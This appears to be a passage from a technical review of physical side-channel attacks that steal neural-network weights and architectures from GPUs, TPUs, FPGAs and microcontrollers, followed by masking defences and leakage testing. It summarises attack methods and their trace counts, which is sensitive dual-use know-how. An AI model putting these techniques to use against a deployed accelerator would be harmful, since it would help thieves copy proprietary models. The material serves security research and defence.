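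The attack on the Orin Nano recovered 316 8-bit weights, all in the first layer. A typical weight took 300,000 traces, and none took more than 3 million. This was fewer than on the older board, although the Orin has eight times as many cores, so the number of cores alone doesn't determine how well a chip is protected. Processing 16 images at once instead of one increased the number of threads 14-fold but raised the number of traces needed only to about 500,000. The chip can run only a limited number of threads at a time, so most of the extra ones wait and add little noise.

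The attacker couldn't recover the second layer of the 8-bit network, but for a different reason. A single instruction on the Orin multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to the sum, so the attacker has to guess four weights at once, with 2³² possible combinations. In the first layer, an attacker can guess one weight at a time by setting the other three inputs to zero. The inputs of deeper layers come from earlier layers, so an attacker can't set them as easily.

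### Using more of the signal

BarraCUDA predicts the activity of one thread and treats everything else as noise. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed that some of this noise also depends on the weight. It attacked the Orin's Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices and do most of the arithmetic in modern networks. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, and the attack predicts the combined Hamming distance of all 16 results. In the simple model above, predicting 16 units instead of one raises ρ fourfold, so the attacker needs a sixteenth as many traces.

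The attackers photographed the chip in infrared light to find its processing blocks and held a probe over one of them. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small convolutional network, again by setting three of every four inputs to zero. They did not extract the second layer.

*Kraken* gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another, and contrasts this with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. This comparison overstates Kraken's advantage, because BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 on the same board with 8-bit weights. Kraken's target was harder to attack, however, because it had more parallel units and ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

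A convolutional layer also uses each weight many times as its filter slides across the image. Kraken can combine readings from several of these moments, which it calls a higher-order attack. By combining three, it identified one of the weights after about 10,000 traces. This method doesn't depend on how a GPU works, so it could reduce the number of traces needed on other chips too.

The same researchers tested whether an attacker could recover weights from a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card and placed an antenna one metre away behind a sheet of glass. They made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the recordings for each input. They tested 5,106 candidate values for each of three weights, and the true values ranked first, fifth and twelfth.

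This experiment shows that weights affect the emissions at that distance, but it falls far short of stealing a model. Each result on this card depends on eight weights, and the researchers assumed they already knew seven of them. Without that knowledge, an attacker would also have to guess the combined contribution of those seven, which gives up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities for each weight. The attacker would also have to keep that contribution constant while varying one input, which isn't possible with a language model because it turns each word into a fixed list of numbers. The researchers say the attack is not yet practical, but they point out that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief would need only those.

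### Recovering only the architecture

A network's architecture is much easier to see than its weights. A layer can occupy the chip for thousands of clock cycles, and its type and size affect the signal throughout, whereas a weight changes a few bits at a time. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) shows that a $3 sensor can pick up enough of the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable to reveal the structure of networks. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 16 main blocks of Llama 3.2 1B in the trace of a single word, recorded on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer. The attack also recovers the model's output and parts of the user's prompt, but not the model's weights.

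*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extensive such attack on a commercial accelerator, Google's Edge TPU. The attack uses the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the type of every layer, the number of neurons or filters, the size and step of the filters, the padding at the edges of the image, and the activation function. Earlier attacks trained a recognition program in advance and failed on unfamiliar networks, whereas this one builds its reference traces, called templates, during the attack. *TPUXtract* reports an accuracy of 99.91%.

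TPUXtract recovers a network's structure but not its weights, so the thief still has to train the network. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2025) report in *AI Attacks AI* that the attack takes about three hours per layer, or roughly six days for a network with 50 layers. In a similar attack on NVDLA, an open-source Nvidia accelerator, they identified the layer settings of a small network with more than 95% accuracy but did not recover its weights. They note that an earlier attack on an Intel accelerator found some correlation with one-bit weights but could not recover all of them.

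An architecture is still useful to a thief because it reduces the cost of training a copy, and because BarraCUDA, Kraken and most query attacks assume the attacker already knows it. The table shows how much of each network the main attacks recovered.

| Attack | Device | Architecture | Weights | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | microcontrollers | layers, neurons, activation functions | all, approximately | about 1,000 to 50,000 |
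| Dubey and colleagues | FPGA | assumed known | some, at selected points | 200 to 45,000 |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | assumed known | some: 9,564 parameters in two layers | up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | assumed known | some: 316 in the first layer | up to 3 million |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | assumed known | some: all 288 in the first layer | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
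| Kraken | RTX 4090, one metre away | assumed known | one of three identified, with seven others given for each | 2 million |
| TPUXtract | Edge TPU | all layer settings | none | not applicable |

### Sensors inside a shared chip

A tenant on a cloud FPGA can sense a neighbour's power use because all circuits on the chip share a power supply. When the neighbour's network draws more current, the voltage drops slightly across the chip. Lower voltage makes transistors switch more slowly, and the tenant can build a circuit that measures the delay.

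One such sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. The attacker counts how often it switches in a fixed time, and a lower count means a lower voltage. Another is a time-to-digital converter, which sends a signal down a long chain of gates and records how far it gets before the next clock tick. Both use ordinary logic that an FPGA customer can configure.

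Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used on-chip sensors to learn how a network's neurons take turns on shared hardware, which is part of its architecture. He also reconstructed the images and sounds that a network was processing. Gupta and colleagues list two other such attacks, one using ring oscillators and one using a time-to-digital converter. Both recovered the architecture, but neither they nor Meyers's attacks recovered weights.

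CPA could in principle use readings from such sensors, and Dubey and colleagues include remote monitors among the possible sources of traces. But a sensor on the shared supply responds to activity across the chip, whereas an attacker with a probe can choose the spot with the strongest signal. The neighbour also has to know the inputs. This is easy if the network answers public queries, because the neighbour can send them, but much harder if the network processes only one company's private data.

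## Recovering a whole network from emissions, with and without queries

The attacks on GPUs in the previous section stopped after one or two layers, but a thief who wants a working copy needs every layer. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how hard that is. Qaiss and colleagues simulated CPA with perfect measurements and still couldn't recover every weight of a small network. Coqueret and colleagues report copying a network with 1.7 million weights by choosing inputs and measuring only whether each ReLU is on or off.

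### Perfect measurements, uncertain weights

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees, without noise, how many bits change each time the chip updates a running sum. The target was a trained eight-layer convolutional network with about 550,000 weights in 16-bit floating point, which classifies 84.45% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. With 150,000 traces, they recovered the first layer exactly but still had wrong weights in several deeper layers. When they simulated an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, they needed fewer than ten noise-free traces to recover the full key.

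AES helps this kind of attacker by scrambling its data. Each byte of the key has only 256 possible values, and one wrong bit in a guess changes about half the bits of the result, so wrong guesses soon stop matching the traces. Wrong guesses are harder to rule out for a network's weights because the network only multiplies and adds. Two neighbouring weights produce almost the same running sum, and rounding can make the sums identical.

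Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits, and the attacker wants to know whether a weight is 1.02 or 1.03.

| Input | Running sum before | New sum if the weight is 1.02 | New sum if the weight is 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.123 | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.327 |
| 0.123 | 40 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 9 | 40 | 49.2 | 49.3 |

In the second row, the chip stores the same number for both weights, so even a perfect probe can't distinguish them. The attacker needs a trace with a larger input or a smaller running sum. Multiplication alone can also make two weights indistinguishable. An input of 0.123 gives 1.23 after rounding for weights of both 9.97 and 9.98, because a step of 0.01 is a much smaller fraction of 9.97 than of 1.02.

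In the simulated network, rounding after the multiplication hid the difference between a weight and its neighbour for about 25% of inputs. For the second weight of a filter, the addition raised this share to about 50%. The share approached 100% for the last weights in long sums, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products.

More traces help recover a weight only if they include new values of its input, and inputs in deep layers vary little. A classifier has to filter out most differences between two pictures of a cat, so its later layers respond to both in much the same way. ReLUs also set many of these layers' inputs to zero. If a weight's input is zero in every trace, the product is zero for every candidate value, and the traces contain no information about the weight.

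Earlier experiments, such as those of Horvath and colleagues, used random weights, so they could not show this problem properly. When Qaiss and colleagues drew weights uniformly between −5 and 5, the values in the network exceeded the range of the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. With the small random weights usually used to start training, the values shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on, whereas it got much further into the trained network. Photographs produced fewer errors than random pixels in nearly every layer, so an attacker needs a stock of realistic pictures.

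### Why a flawed copy still works

A thief who only wants a copy of similar accuracy needs far fewer traces. The table shows how many this took in the noise-free simulation for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are standard designs for image classifiers.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces for a copy of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | about 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
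| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | 92.59% | more than 200,000 |

Adversarial examples designed with the 5,000-trace copy of the small network also fooled the original about as often as ones designed with its true weights.

These copies work because small errors tend to disappear. The rounding that keeps the attacker from recovering the last digit of a weight often also keeps that digit from affecting the rest of the network. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a filter by the smallest possible amount and followed the running sum. Within a few additions, it was identical to the original sum in more than 80% of cases. ReLUs also remove errors. If the correct value is −0.30 and the copy computes −0.29, both become zero. Convolutions and max pooling can spread errors, because each output depends on several inputs and a single wrong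 input can change it. The share of wrong values therefore rises and falls from one step to the next instead of growing throughout.

A wrong sign does much more damage. When all of a neuron's inputs are zero or positive, reversing the signs of all its weights reverses the sign of every running sum. In floating point, this changes only the sign bit, so successive sums differ in the same number of bits as before and the correlation barely changes. The small network has this problem only in its last layer, where a reversed neuron makes the copy consistently misjudge one class. The attacker can spot this with a few labelled photographs and flip the signs back. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the problem affects all the deeper layers, where the attacker checks which sign gives higher correlations in the next layer.

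A convolution reuses each weight at many positions, and the inputs vary more at some positions than at others. The attack on VGG-11 also had to account for this difference. It failed with 40,000 traces and one fixed position, but when the attacker chose the position with the most distinct input values for each weight, the copy matched the original's accuracy.

ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11, but the attack failed in its next-to-last layer even with ten times as many traces. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. In VGG-11, they needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The growth can't have continued at that rate, because doubling with every layer after the fifth would give 320,000 traces for the eleventh, and 20,000 were enough for the whole network.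 The exact form of the growth remains uncertain because there are results for only three networks and no final figure for the deepest.

Computing time also limits these attacks. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on a graphics card, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. An attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and train the rest, which takes fewer labelled images than training the whole network.

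The simulated attack was also easier than a real one. Most of these layers come with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of values with four stored numbers. Qaiss and colleagues left these numbers out of the extraction, but a real thief would have to find them too.

### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues then added random noise to the simulated traces, measuring the noise in units of the signal from one changing bit. With a standard deviation of 4, recovering a working copy of the small network took about 200,000 traces, 40 times as many as without noise. With a standard deviation of 8, it took about 400,000, and with 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

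Real GPUs are much noisier. To estimate by how much, the researchers simulated BarraCUDA's attack on random weights and raised the noise until their success rate was similar to that of the physical experiment, which happened at a standard deviation of 850. The number of changing bits in a random 16-bit value has a standard deviation of only 2, so the correlation for the right guess is about 2/850. By the formula N = 16/ρ² from the previous section, the attacker needs about 2.9 million traces to tell the right weight from chance, and many more to rule out its neighbours.

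At this noise level, 12.24 million traces revealed only 33.9% of the first-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet-B0 exactly, and 1.7% of those in the second. Some of the wrong weights may have been near misses, but the much lower share in the second layer suggests that many were not. For strong noise, the formula implies that the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise. Scaling up the small network's 200,000 traces this way gives several billion. Mohammadi and colleagues report that BarraCUDA recorded about 15 million traces in ten days. At that speed, every billion traces would take almost two years.

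This estimate applies to one GPU board that calculates in 16-bit floating point. Small processors produce much less noise. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of a 32-bit weight from an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They succeeded in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, after recording 50,000 practice traces with known weights on the same board. But they attacked only one weight, the easiest in the network. It is used in the first multiplication of the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input and no earlier sum can hide small differences.

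Chips that calculate with integers may also be easier targets. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and adding integers involves no rounding if the register is large enough. BarraCUDA needed far fewer traces for 8-bit weights than for 16-bit ones. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work, so their results don't show that an 8-bit accelerator is safe.

### One bit per neuron

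Coqueret and colleagues use the chip's emissions only to learn whether a neuron is on or off, and find the weights by choosing inputs. Because they don't guess weights, they avoid the problem of neighbouring weights.

The idea goes back to a timing attack in *Leaky Nets* (2021), where Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan found that ReLU on three microcontrollers took different times for positive and negative values. They set all inputs but one to zero and raised the remaining input from 0 towards 255 until the timing changed. For one neuron with a weight of about 0.26 and a bias of about −50.9, the timing changed at an input of 196, where 0.26 · 196 ≈ 50.9. The switching point therefore reveals the ratio of the bias to the weight. Combined with the timing of multiplications, this method recovered all the weights of a two-layer digit classifier to within 1%, using only whole-number inputs.

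The first neuron of the example network in the section on queries computes 2x₁ + x₂. An attacker who can observe its ReLU holds x₂ at −2 and finds the neuron off at x₁ = 0 and on at x₁ = 2. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to the switching point, x₁ = 1. With x₂ at −4, the switch comes at x₁ = 2. The neuron's sum is zero at both points:

w₁ − 2w₂ + b = 0

2w₁ − 4w₂ + b = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 2w₂, so b = 0. The attacker now knows the neuron's signature without having used any scores or classes.

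Recovering a neuron with n inputs requires n such points. For a deeper layer, the equations use the outputs of the layers already recovered. The later layers don't matter, because the attacker observes the neuron directly instead of looking for its effect on the final answer. The attacker can therefore solve for each layer separately with linear equations.

Signs are also easier to find, because the attacker tries at most two combinations of them per layer. A program sorts the traces into two groups by similarity, without knowing which group means "on". Every ReLU runs the same code, so one guess about which group is "on" determines the signs of a whole layer. If the guess is wrong, the equations for the next layer don't fit, and the attacker reverses it.

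The attacker also knows which neuron each critical point belongs to, so they don't need to sort measurements by neuron. A probe can detect a switch even when max pooling hides it from the network's output. As in cross-layer extraction, the attacker can leave out neurons that are almost always off and include always-on neurons in the equations for the next layer.

### How well the combined attack works

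Coqueret and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of an STM32F767ZI, an Arm Cortex-M7 microcontroller, while it ran networks in 32-bit floating point with the manufacturer's software, X-Cube-AI. They needed no practice device with known weights. In a test on 12 neurons, they identified a neuron's state correctly from a single trace 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over 13 traces raises this to 99.9%.

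However, the complete extractions assumed that every reading was correct. The table gives the results for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first MLP has the same structure as the one Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues attacked with hard labels. MobileNetv1, an image classifier for phones, normally has millions of weights.

| Network | Weights | Number format | Queries | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
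| MLP from the hard-label attack | 935,370 | 64-bit | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Larger MLP | 1,721,802 | 32-bit | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetv1 | 5,234 | 32-bit | about 400,000 | 88.4% |

These query counts are far smaller than the billions that Ito and colleagues needed for networks with only 16 neurons per hidden layer. The copies are also much better than ordinary training produces with the same queries. A copy of the MobileNetv1 trained on the answers to these random inputs agreed with the original on only 21.1% of the test photographs.

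Most of the queries for the larger MLP go into its first layer, which has 512 neurons with 3,072 inputs each. Finding one critical point takes about 40 readings, so the layer requires 63 million readings.

Errors in the readings would be a serious problem at this scale. With single traces, the chance that all 40 readings for a point are right is 0.859⁴⁰, or about 0.2%. If each reading is 99.9% accurate, the chance rises to 96%, which still leaves about 120 wrong points among the 3,072 for each neuron in the first layer. Coqueret and colleagues suggest collecting extra points and solving the equations with many different subsets, but they haven't tested this. Taking more traces per reading would also work if the errors are independent. About 31 would bring the error rate below one in a million, but this would require two billion traces in total, which would take eight months to record on a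 chip that answers 100 times per second.

The larger MLP would also need extra memory on this device, because it occupies 6.9 MB at four bytes per weight and the board has 2 MB of flash. The 93.2% is therefore best understood as what the method can achieve with perfect readings, while the physical measurements show that readings of this kind are possible on a real chip.

Both studies thus assume perfect measurements. The simulation by Qaiss and colleagues is still strong evidence about the limits of ordinary CPA on floating-point networks, because if the method fails without noise, it will also fail with noise. The combined attack, however, may fail when there are reading errors even if it succeeds without them.

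In the combined attack, small errors can grow from layer to layer, because each layer's equations use values calculated from the layers before. In the shortened MobileNetv1, the largest error in a weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. An attacker who uses CPA picks each weight from the list of numbers that the chip can store, so a correct pick has no error. In the combined attack, the attacker can't round a result to the nearest of these numbers, because each neuron's weights are known only up to a scale factor.

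Most of the disagreement between the copy and the original comes from the last layer. This layer has no ReLU to observe, so Coqueret and colleagues trained it on the winning classes instead. When they replaced the copied MobileNetv1's last layer with the original's, label agreement rose from 88.4% to 99.56%.

A second measurement might close this gap. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) measured a microcontroller's emissions while it computed the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. From these emissions they recovered the scores, which the device does not output. With the scores, an attacker could solve for the last layer instead of training it, but the measurement requires a practice device.

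The copies are dangerous even without the exact last layer. Coqueret and colleagues designed adversarial examples on the copies and tried them on the originals. The success rates in their abstract are 95.8% and 96.7%. In the detailed results for the larger MLP and the MobileNetv1, the rates range from 90.3% to 98.6%, depending on the network and how the images were altered.

### What a defence has to cover

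The ReLU in these experiments already had a countermeasure against timing attacks. X-Cube-AI uses a constant-time version of the kind Maji and colleagues had proposed. It copies the sign bit across a whole register and inverts the result, which gives 32 ones for a positive value and 32 zeros for a negative one. A bitwise AND of this pattern with the value then keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Both cases take the same number of steps, but their patterns differ in all 32 bits.

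Changing bits draws power, so this code turns a single secret bit into an unusually strong signal. Maji and colleagues noticed the weakness in their own design. In a t-test comparing positive and negative inputs, the t-statistic passed the usual threshold of 4.5 after about 25 measurements. An attacker using CPA on the MACs has to find one weight among tens of thousands of candidates that leak almost the same signal, while at the ReLU there are only two possibilities, and their signals are very different. A designer who protects only the multiplications may therefore leave the activation function, the easier target, exposed.

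Software attackers can exploit the same kind of leak without a probe. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked a network inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. The operating system can still interrupt the enclave after each instruction and count the steps. Some activation functions use an exponential, whose code takes a different path for inputs above about 88.7. If an input of 3.2164 reaches this limit in a neuron with one weight and no bias, the weight must be 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. In a network with 11 inputs, the attack recovered all 1,200 weights and biases of the first layer with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per parameter after an initial calibration.

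The ReLU in the same software was safe under the compiler's default settings because the compiled code happened to have no branches. With optimisation switched off, the compiler produced a branch, and the attacker could again see whether the input was positive. So a developer can't judge this leak from the source code alone and has to check the compiled program on the chip that will run it.

Defences against queries offer little protection here. Rounding the scores or returning only the class doesn't hinder an attacker who ignores the answers until the last layer. Training neurons to resemble each other should also be much less effective, since the probe shows which neuron has switched. No one seems to have tested this combination, though. Limiting the number of queries still helps, because the attack needs millions of them. Accepting only ordinary pictures as input also helps, because it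 makes critical points harder to locate precisely.

A chip that passes a CPA test may still be vulnerable to the combined attack. CPA tests usually look for leakage of a weight while the inputs vary at random. The combined attack instead repeats chosen inputs and looks for leakage of one bit at a different point in the computation. A thorough evaluation would give the attacker both chosen inputs and traces, and would cover the activation functions as well as the MACs.

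It is unclear how far the threat extends beyond microcontrollers. An accelerator computes many ReLUs at once, so their signals overlap, and Coqueret and colleagues have not tried the attack on GPUs, FPGAs or networks with 8-bit weights. They suggest, but have not tested, three countermeasures: computing the ReLU on values split into random shares, replacing it with a lookup table, and running the neurons in a different random order each time.

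## Masking the computation with random shares

Both attacks in the previous section depend on values that the chip calculates from the secret weights. CPA tracks the running sum, and the combined attack detects whether each ReLU is on or off. A masked chip splits such values into random pieces, called shares, and calculates with them. It recombines the shares only for the final answer, so an attacker who measures a single value before then sees a random number.

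### Calculating with shares

In arithmetic masking, the shares of a value add up to it modulo a fixed number K, which means that the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by K. A scheme of order d splits a value x into d + 1 shares:

x = x₀ + x₁ + … + x_d (mod K).

The chip draws d of the shares uniformly at random from the integers 0 to K − 1 and chooses the last one so that all the shares sum to x modulo K. Any d of the shares, taken together, are then independent of x. Most masked networks use two shares, so they have order one.

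Suppose K is 16, and the numbers 8 to 15 stand for −8 to −1. A neuron has the weights 3 and −2 and receives the inputs 2 and 4. For the weight 3, the chip draws 12 as the first share. The second share must be 7, because 12 + 7 = 19, which is 3 modulo 16. For the weight −2, stored as 14, the chip draws 5, so the second share is 9.

| Step | True value | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
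| First weight | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Times the input 2 | 6 | 24, leaves 8 | 14 |
| Second weight | 14 (−2) | 5 | 9 |
| Times the input 4 | 8 (−8) | 20, leaves 4 | 36, leaves 4 |
| Sum of the products | 14 (−2) | 8 + 4 = 12 | 14 + 4 = 18, leaves 2 |

The final shares, 12 and 2, add up to 14, which stands for −2, the correct sum. The chip never had to combine the shares along the way, because it can do both multiplication by a known number and addition on each share separately, using two MACs in place of one.

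An attacker using CPA might guess correctly that the first weight is 3 and predict the power for a product of 6. The prediction doesn't correlate with the traces, because the chip handles 8 and 14 this time, and perhaps 2 and 4 or 10 and 12 next time.

Some designs split the inputs instead of the weights. The chip turns a pixel p into the shares r and p − r and multiplies both by the weight, so the running sums are random as before. But the weight passes through the circuit unmasked. Dubey and Aysu, in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, point out that this makes template attacks possible, in which the attacker first learns from a practice device what known weights look like in a trace. CPA can't use this leak, because an unchanging weight adds the same amount of power to every trace. Splitting both the input and the weight would remove the leak, but each product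 would then have four parts, and adding them safely requires fresh random numbers.

### Why ReLUs and comparisons cost more

The neuron's sum is −2, so its ReLU should output 0. Applying the ReLU to each share separately gives 2 instead, because the first share, 12, stands for −4 and becomes 0, while the second stays at 2. The signs of the shares also don't determine the sign of the sum, since 7 and 7 are both positive but add up to −2 as well.

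Boolean masking makes it possible to work on the sign alone. Its shares combine by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The number 3, or 0011, might have the shares 1010 and 1001. Each bit has its own pair of shares, including the bit that holds the sign. XOR works on each share separately, and the chip can invert a bit by inverting one of its shares. The expensive operation is AND, which mixes the shares:

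ab = (a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁.

The circuit starts with a fresh random bit r and XORs the four products into it one at a time, because combining the first two products directly would give a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀b, which depends on the secret b. The result and r are the two shares of ab. A single AND gate becomes four AND gates, four XOR gates and a random bit. With three shares, there are nine products.

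A ReLU ANDs the inverted sign bit with every other bit, so a 16-bit ReLU takes 15 masked ANDs. For max pooling, the chip subtracts one value from another, reads the masked sign of the difference, and uses it to select the larger value. A window of four values needs three such comparisons, and the network's last step, finding the highest of ten scores, needs nine.

Addition takes little computation with arithmetic shares but much more with Boolean shares, because of the carries. The carry from adding bits a and b and an incoming carry c is ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca, so each bit position needs three masked ANDs. A 20-bit addition needs 60 masked ANDs, and a neuron with 784 inputs needs about 47,000.

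A designer can avoid most of this by using arithmetic shares for the sums and switching to Boolean shares for the ReLU. The chip converts by splitting every bit of the two arithmetic shares into Boolean shares and adding them with a masked adder. It does this once per neuron instead of once per input, then converts back after the ReLU. The conversions still add substantial overhead. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent, in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares*, note that masking arithmetic or logic alone is efficient, but that alternating between them is much less efficient. Hutter and Rezaei Shahmirzadi, in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, write that researchers have studied the conversion back to arithmetic shares mainly in software.

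Ordinary integers cause another problem because they don't wrap around. Suppose a chip masks a pixel of 10 by subtracting a random number from 0 to 255, then multiplies the result by a weight of +1 or −1. The resulting share is negative 96% of the time if the weight is +1 but only 4% if it is −1, so the sign bit reveals the weight. MaskedNet, the FPGA design from the section on power use, had this kind of leak, and its designers protected the sign bit with a circuit meant to draw constant power.

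Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *ModuloNET*, instead redesigned the network to calculate modulo K throughout. This doesn't change the results as long as K is at least twice the largest absolute value that occurs. With K = 2¹³, many values wrapped around and the error rate on handwritten digits was about 36%. It fell to 1.5% with 2¹⁴ and 1.23% with 2¹⁵. They chose 2¹⁵, and the network lost less than 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on digits and less than one point on CIFAR-10.

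Floating-point numbers work poorly for masking because rounding destroys small values when the shares are large. If a chip keeps three significant digits and splits a weight of 0.123 using a random share of 1,000, the other share should be −999.877, but the chip stores it as −1,000. The two shares then add up to zero instead of 0.123. Masked networks therefore use integers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point.

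### What first-order security covers

Two shares protect against first-order attacks, which use the average power at one moment. A second-order attack combines readings from two moments or uses the spread of readings at one moment. Suppose a chip handles both shares of a secret bit at once, and its power use equals the number of shares that are 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the power is 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, one share is 0 and the other is 1, so the power is always 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the readings vary only when the secret is 0.

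Noise makes such differences much harder to find. When noise is already strong, doubling it means that a first-order attack on an unprotected chip needs four times as many traces, while a second-order attack on a masked chip needs about 16 times as many. Masking therefore works best on a noisy chip and may add little protection on a low-noise microcontroller.

Proofs of security describe the attacker as someone who can read a few wires. Dubey and Aysu define a circuit as t-probing secure if the values on any t of its wires, taken together, are independent of all secrets. The proofs rest on assumptions that real hardware can violate:

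- The random bits must be fresh and unpredictable. Designers switch off the random number generator only to check that their test equipment can detect leakage.
- The attacker must not be able to probe the circuit that creates the shares, since it handles unmasked values.
- Each share must leak on its own. If a register holds the share 1010 and the chip overwrites it with 1001, two bits change. That is exactly the number of ones in the secret, 0011, so an ordinary first-order attack works again.

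Glitches break the last assumption even in a carefully arranged circuit. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output can switch several times before it settles. If the random bit r arrives late at a masked AND, the circuit briefly calculates a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, which equals a₀b, and the power it draws then depends on b. The stricter glitch-extended model accounts for this by letting a probe on one wire also show all the signals feeding into it, back to the last register.

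Registers are the usual remedy, because they hold signals back until all of them have arrived. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) found no first-order leakage from their masked AND gate with registers. A more compact version, which fits the whole gate into one FPGA lookup table, cut the design's area to between a third and two fifths but leaked after about 270,000 traces.

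They argue that this weaker version could still be good enough, because query attacks already steal similar networks with a few million queries. The argument is doubtful because the leak appears at a fraction of that number. The query attacks they have in mind also need numerical scores and the sharp bends of ReLUs, but their network returns only a class and uses activations that jump between −1 and +1.

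ModuloNET uses domain-oriented masking, which keeps two shares in separate halves of the circuit. Wherever a product mixes the halves, the circuit adds a fresh random bit and stores the result in a register before using it. Google's open-source security chip, OpenTitan, uses the same method. A threshold implementation instead avoids glitches by splitting each value into at least three shares and calculating each part of an AND without using one of them, for example a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂. This part of the circuit can't combine all three shares of a or b, however late the signals arrive.

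Heat can also make a masked network leak despite its proofs. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) cites a 2024 attack on masked networks by Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues, who found first-order leakage in ModuloNET when they raised the chip's temperature while feeding it alternating inputs. An external heater had a similar effect. ModuloNET had passed its tests and came with proofs for its main circuits, but those proofs don't model temperature.

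### What a passed leakage test proves

Designers check a finished chip with TVLA, the t-test described in the section on power use. The tester records traces for one fixed image and for random images, in random order, and compares the averages of the two groups at every reading. Even with no leak, the t-value crosses the usual threshold of ±4.5 by chance at about seven readings in a million, so a single crossing in a long trace may not indicate a leak.

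Passing the test shows only that a design passes with the number of traces used. The t-value of a real leak grows with the square root of that number, so a leak with a t-value of 3 after one million traces would typically reach 4.5 after 2.25 million. Designers often stop recording traces for lack of time. Dubey and colleagues needed a week to record two million traces of their 2021 design and three days to calculate one plot from them. They estimate that 100 million traces, a number already reached in tests of ciphers, would take about a year.

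The ordinary first-order test also compares only averages, so it can't detect second-order leakage. In the 2021 tests, 32 copies of the masked AND passed the first-order test but clearly failed the second-order one with 500,000 traces. One million traces of the whole network weren't enough to show second-order leakage, but its designers expect second-order attacks and leave higher-order masking to future work.

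The test can also miss unmasked weights, a less obvious gap that matters more for weight theft. Both groups of traces come from the same network, so a weight that moves across the chip unmasked adds the same power to both and cancels out in the comparison. A design that splits only its inputs into shares can therefore pass the test and still be open to template attacks. To find this leak, a tester would have to keep the image fixed and change the weights, as BarraCUDA did.

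A failed leakage test doesn't always mean the weights are at risk. Several masked networks fail in the first layer because the chip has to load the pixels before it can split them into random shares. The attacker already knows the pixels, so this leak alone doesn't expose the weights.

### Masked designs and what they cost

The 2021 design by Dubey and colleagues uses Boolean shares throughout. Its network recognises handwritten digits and has three hidden layers of 1,010 neurons, with weights of −1 or +1. The unprotected version has a single adder and takes about 2.85 million clock cycles per image. Masking raised the cycle count by only 3%, but it increased the number of lookup tables, which serve as logic gates on an FPGA, 5.4-fold and the number of registers 6.8-fold. A faster adder reduced these increases to 4.7-fold and 6.6-fold. The abstract gives 5.4 and 4.7 as the overhead in area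 multiplied by delay, but these figures cover only the lookup tables. Counting registers too, as the paper does elsewhere, gives about 6.1 and 5.7.

The delay is small even though the first masked adder takes 100 cycles instead of one. If the adder had to finish each sum before starting the next, the chip would be about 100 times slower. The designers instead let it work on 101 neurons in turn, so it starts a new addition every cycle. The chip has to store 101 unfinished sums, which takes up more than half of its lookup tables. The faster adder needs storage for only 32 sums but uses more random bits. In that version, the random number generators alone use 3,112 lookup tables, compared with 1,833 for the entire unprotected network.

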